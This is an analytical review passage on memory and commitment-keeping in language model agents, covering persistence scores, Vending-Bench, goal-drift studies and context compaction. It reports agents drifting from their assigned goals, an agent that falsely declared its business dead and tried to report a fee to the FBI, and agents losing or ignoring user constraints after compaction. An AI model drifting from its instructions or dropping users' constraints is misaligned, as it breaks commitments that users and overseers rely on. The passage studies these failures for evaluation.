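The symposium paper *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) gives exact definitions for this kind of failure. It breaks down a description such as "the archive's agent, who never allows copies and must deliver the diary in 2056" into ingredients, here a role, a constraint and a goal. Each ingredient corresponds to a concrete condition in the harness, such as certain words being in the context window or a certain switch being on. An ingredient is active at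 a step if its condition holds in a way that can affect the model's next output. A ban that exists only in an unread file is stored but not active.

They then look at a stretch of several consecutive steps and distinguish two conditions:

- Occurrence: each ingredient is active at some step in the stretch.
- Co-instantiation: at one single step, all the ingredients are active together.

If all the parts of an agent's description are active at the same step (co-instantiation), then each part is active at some step (occurrence), but the reverse doesn't follow. Over three steps, the role might be active only at the first, the ban only at the second and the deadline only at the third. An agent questioned about each in turn would answer every question correctly, but it would never have the whole description available for a decision.

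The paper turns this into two scores. The weak persistence score is the share of stretches in which every ingredient occurs, and the strong persistence score is the share in which they are all active at once. If the archive agent's ingredients all occurred in each of 20 stretches but were all active at once in only five, its weak score would be 1 and its strong score 0.25. Evaluators can compute both from a log of what was in the window at each step. For an agent whose whole description stays in its opening instructions, both scores would be 1 by design, so the difference between them matters mainly for agents that fetch parts of their description from storage.

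A high strong score shows that the ban was available to the model, but the model may still not have acted on it. The score can also be too strict, since a model needs the ban but not the deadline to refuse a copy. People rarely have their name, role and long-term goals in mind when they do the right thing. The scores are most useful if evaluators choose ingredients that a particular decision needs.

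Perrier and Bennett also connect the distinction to consciousness. Under one postulate, Chord, a conscious moment requires all its ingredients to be active at a single step. Under another, Arpeggio, the ingredients of some conscious moments can be spread over a stretch of time, like the notes of a chord played one after another. Perrier and Bennett don't settle which postulate is true. Their only claim about moral status is that debates about it become harder when the thing in question is not stable over time.

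### A test of continuity

Natangelo wants to know whether a system remains the same interlocutor over time. His test has five parts, which he considers individually necessary and sufficient only together:

1. Situated memory. Without reminders, the system keeps important facts, places them correctly in time and brings them up when they are relevant.
2. Goal persistence. It keeps its declared aims until it completes or openly revises them, and it puts accuracy and safety before pleasing the user.
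3. Autonomous self-correction. It notices its own contradictions and makes its corrections last.
4. Stylistic and semantic stability. It keeps its manner of speaking and its positions on facts and values, and explains any change.
5. Persona and role continuity. It keeps its declared identity and role, along with the limits that come with the role.

In his illustration of the third, a system has a note that the user has favism, an inherited condition that makes certain drugs dangerous. The system recommends aspirin for a painful infection. The user objects, and the system recommends an antibiotic that carries the same risk. The fact is in storage and the user has just repeated it, but the system still doesn't apply it in its next answer.

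Natangelo argues that current architectures systematically fail his test. He says larger models and longer context windows will not help because the model retains nothing between calls, and what companies call memory is retrieval, not retention. His test is a conceptual framework without thresholds, so it can't yet measure how badly any system fails.

Natangelo's architectural argument is less convincing than his examples. If a harness gave the model the note about favism before every answer, and the model reliably acted on it, the user would be as safe as with a doctor who remembered. On the automaton view, the two are equivalent. Natangelo could reply that the model would still only appear to remember. That may matter to the system's sense of continuity, if it could have one, but it doesn't affect whether the system keeps its commitments.

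The test also measures reliability more than persistence. Clive Wearing would fail its first part completely, and a politician who quietly changed his views would fail the fourth, but both would still be the same people. People could depend on a system that passed all five parts, and most users probably want to know whether they can depend on a system.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks that these models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has run most models about eight times on each task, measured how long people take over the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts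 a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

This measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled human. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours or remembers what it did 16 hours ago. A model might finish such a task much faster and without filling its context window. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read at once and whether a system keeps information between sessions. Each can vary independently of the others. METR's tasks are also software tasks, so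 an agent that has lost its transcript can often recover much of its history by rereading the code it wrote.

Keeping any of the archivist's promises would not raise a model's time horizon, because refusing a copy takes a human expert only a few seconds, though it is difficult to refuse again in 2049.

### The vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents can keep up a simple job for a long time by having nine models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and refill the machine. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could store notes in three kinds of database with no set size limit. Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens.

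The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours. But in its worst run Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing, and on average every model stopped selling before its run ended.

Backlund and Petersson compared the day sales stopped with the day the model's context window first filled. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sales stopped on day 102 on average, and the window filled on day 51. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.17, and they concluded that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits".

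Their figures don't support quite so strong a conclusion. The low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its window filled on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. A high correlation wouldn't prove that memory limits caused the breakdowns, because a model that does little each day takes longer to fill its window and also gets through more days in 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson were mainly testing whether models fail because their input keeps growing, and breakdowns long after the window has stopped growing are evidence against that explanation. But this timing is consistent with forgetting. An agent with a sliding window loses nothing until the window is full, so breakdowns caused by forgetting should come some time afterwards, as they did on average in seven of the nine models.

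The logs are better evidence that memory was not the main problem. In a typical failure, the agent received an email confirming an order and giving the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it treated the goods as already delivered and told a sub-agent to put them in the machine. It got an error message because the goods would not arrive until later that day. The agent had the date but drew the wrong conclusion from it, then tried to solve a problem that would have disappeared if it had waited.

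Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents with larger windows did worse. Each size had only five runs, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of memory. The agents with smaller windows also did not use their notes noticeably more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad but never retrieved any of them.

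Remembering may even have prolonged some of the failures. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent announced that it had closed the business, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. For hundreds of messages afterwards, it answered every prompt to continue by repeating that the business was dead. By then, its context window would have been full of its own statements that the business was closed. Similarly, a player in the lending game who sees his own last move can keep up a grudge forever. In another run, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped working for several hundred messages and recovered only after it noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to restock.

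Newer models might fail for other reasons, or much later. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several successors to the test, including Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year.

### Drifting from a goal that is still in view

An agent can also gradually stop pursuing the goal it started with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing ones, or having them first pursue a different goal as a means to an end. They compared each agent's behaviour with a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted to some extent, more so when a long task required them to adapt and when something in their surroundings pushed against the original goal.

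To find the cause, Arike and colleagues changed parts of the set-up one at a time. Their evidence suggests that as the text grows, agents become more likely to continue whatever pattern they find in it. An agent that has spent 80,000 tokens buying shares for one purpose tends to go on buying them, even if its instructions now give a different purpose. If those instructions are still in the window, the agent can still read them, but they are a small part of a text that mostly records buying for the old purpose. A later paper, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), likewise argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

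In *The Memory Curse*, a long record of past rounds similarly made some models stop cooperating. A shorter memory might have helped in both cases. The archivist's successor could have the same trouble. If the files show forty years of exceptions for important visitors, she may treat the exceptions as the rule, even though the contract is on top of the pile.

### Removing one memory at a time

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built an agent whose prompts never include its transcript. It plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player builds a deck over a long series of fights. A typical run involves 67 strategic decisions. For each decision, the harness writes a fresh prompt from up to five separate stores: standing instructions, the format of legal moves, the rules of the game, summaries of earlier games, and advice for particular situations (called "skills").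 The prompt therefore stays about the same length however long the game lasts, and the researchers can remove one store without changing the others.

The agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, and played ten games in each of five conditions at the lowest difficulty:

| Condition | Games won |
|---|---|
| Strict prompt, no skills or summaries of earlier games | 3 of 10 |
| Fuller prompt, still without them | 4 of 10 |
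| With skills written by people | 6 of 10 |
| With skills from filled-in templates | 6 of 10 |
| With skills written by people and summaries of earlier games | 6 of 10 |

The summaries, the closest thing here to episodic memory, added no wins. The skills may have helped, but a difference between 3 and 6 wins in ten games could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.37). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Cheng and colleagues would need about 42 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The complete set of stores, taken from Gemini's games, raised the average score of Qwen 3.6 27B but lowered that of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither model won any of its five games with or without the stores.

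The team also ran two publicly available agents that keep adding to one transcript. Neither won any of its five games, and in one case the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens, compared with around 5,000 for the strategic part of the bounded prompt. But these agents differed from the team's own in many other ways, and one kept making invalid moves. Cheng and colleagues say a fair comparison would put a growing transcript into their own harness, which they have not yet done.

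A small memory is less of a handicap in the game because the player's deck, health and position show the results of all the earlier decisions. An agent can often play well without knowing how it got there. A small memory is a greater handicap in the archive, where nothing in a reader's request for page 12 or on the shelf shows that someone once promised to refuse it.

### What a summary leaves out

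Most agents in use today compact their context by summarizing it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. When each summary is based on the previous one, losses can build up as they do with repeated copying. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that an agent can't tell from the compacted text alone that something has been left out.

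Summaries can lose recent details as well as old ones. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a summary can compress an agent's latest findings so heavily that the agent has to work them out again. The agent wastes time but can recover those findings, whereas it can't rediscover an instruction that somebody gave once in conversation.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) focuses on such side constraints, which limit how the agent should do a task without being part of the task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which compaction preserved on average only 17% of users' constraints, while copying them out separately and pinning them to the context window kept most of them.

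Agents often complete their tasks anyway. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested several compaction methods with leading agents on tasks that take hours, and none consistently did better than letting the agent write its own summary. Even saving the full transcript to a file the agent could consult gave no consistent advantage.

The two results are compatible if the usual benchmarks rarely depend on anything a summary loses. A benchmark task's goal is typically in the opening prompt, which survives compaction, and the agent can recover much of the rest from its files. In real sessions, according to the same paper, many of the user's instructions exist only in the conversation. An agent could therefore have a time horizon of many hours and still forget that someone asked it, in passing, to leave one folder alone. The archive's agent is more likely to lose a promise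 made in a message on the second day than one in its opening instructions.

### Telling forgetting from other failures

When an agent breaks a commitment after a long run, the commitment may no longer be stored anywhere, or it may be in a file the agent didn't open. It may also have been in the context window while the model followed some other pattern or drew a bad inference. Only the first two are memory failures, and a success rate can't distinguish them from the others.

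*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes three ways to strain an agent's memory, but leaves the experiment to future work: increase the distance between a fact and its use, insert facts that contradict later ones, and continue the session past the end of the context window. These changes would show when an agent starts to fail, but they wouldn't by themselves show why, because a longer session also contains more distracting text.

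Because researchers can save an agent's entire state, they could go back and find out. They would store the window and the files at every step, wait for a run to fail, and return to the moment just before the first bad decision. From there they would start, say, a hundred copies in each of four conditions, since a model can respond differently to the same text:

1. The copy continues unchanged.
2. The researchers insert the relevant rule or fact just before the decision.
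3. They insert an irrelevant passage of the same length in the same place.
4. They replace the agent's own recent messages with a neutral list of the facts in them.

Suppose the archive's agent sends page 12 to the reader in 90 of the unchanged copies and in 88 of those with the irrelevant passage, but in only four of those with the ban inserted. If the ban was missing from the window in the original run, the agent failed because it had lost the rule or hadn't retrieved it, and the files would show which. If the ban was already in the window, the agent failed to use it, and a larger memory wouldn't have helped. If only the fourth change made a difference, the agent was probably following its own earlier conduct. If the agent sent the page in all four conditions, the more likely cause would be the model's judgment or how it understood the rule.

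Judging from the vending-machine logs, reinserting the supplier's email should do little to reduce the delivery errors, because the agents already had the date. Adding a line saying "goods may arrive later in the day" might prevent most of them, but the agents had never known that. Researchers running the test would have to restore only information that had once been in the context window, so that they don't count ignorance as forgetting.
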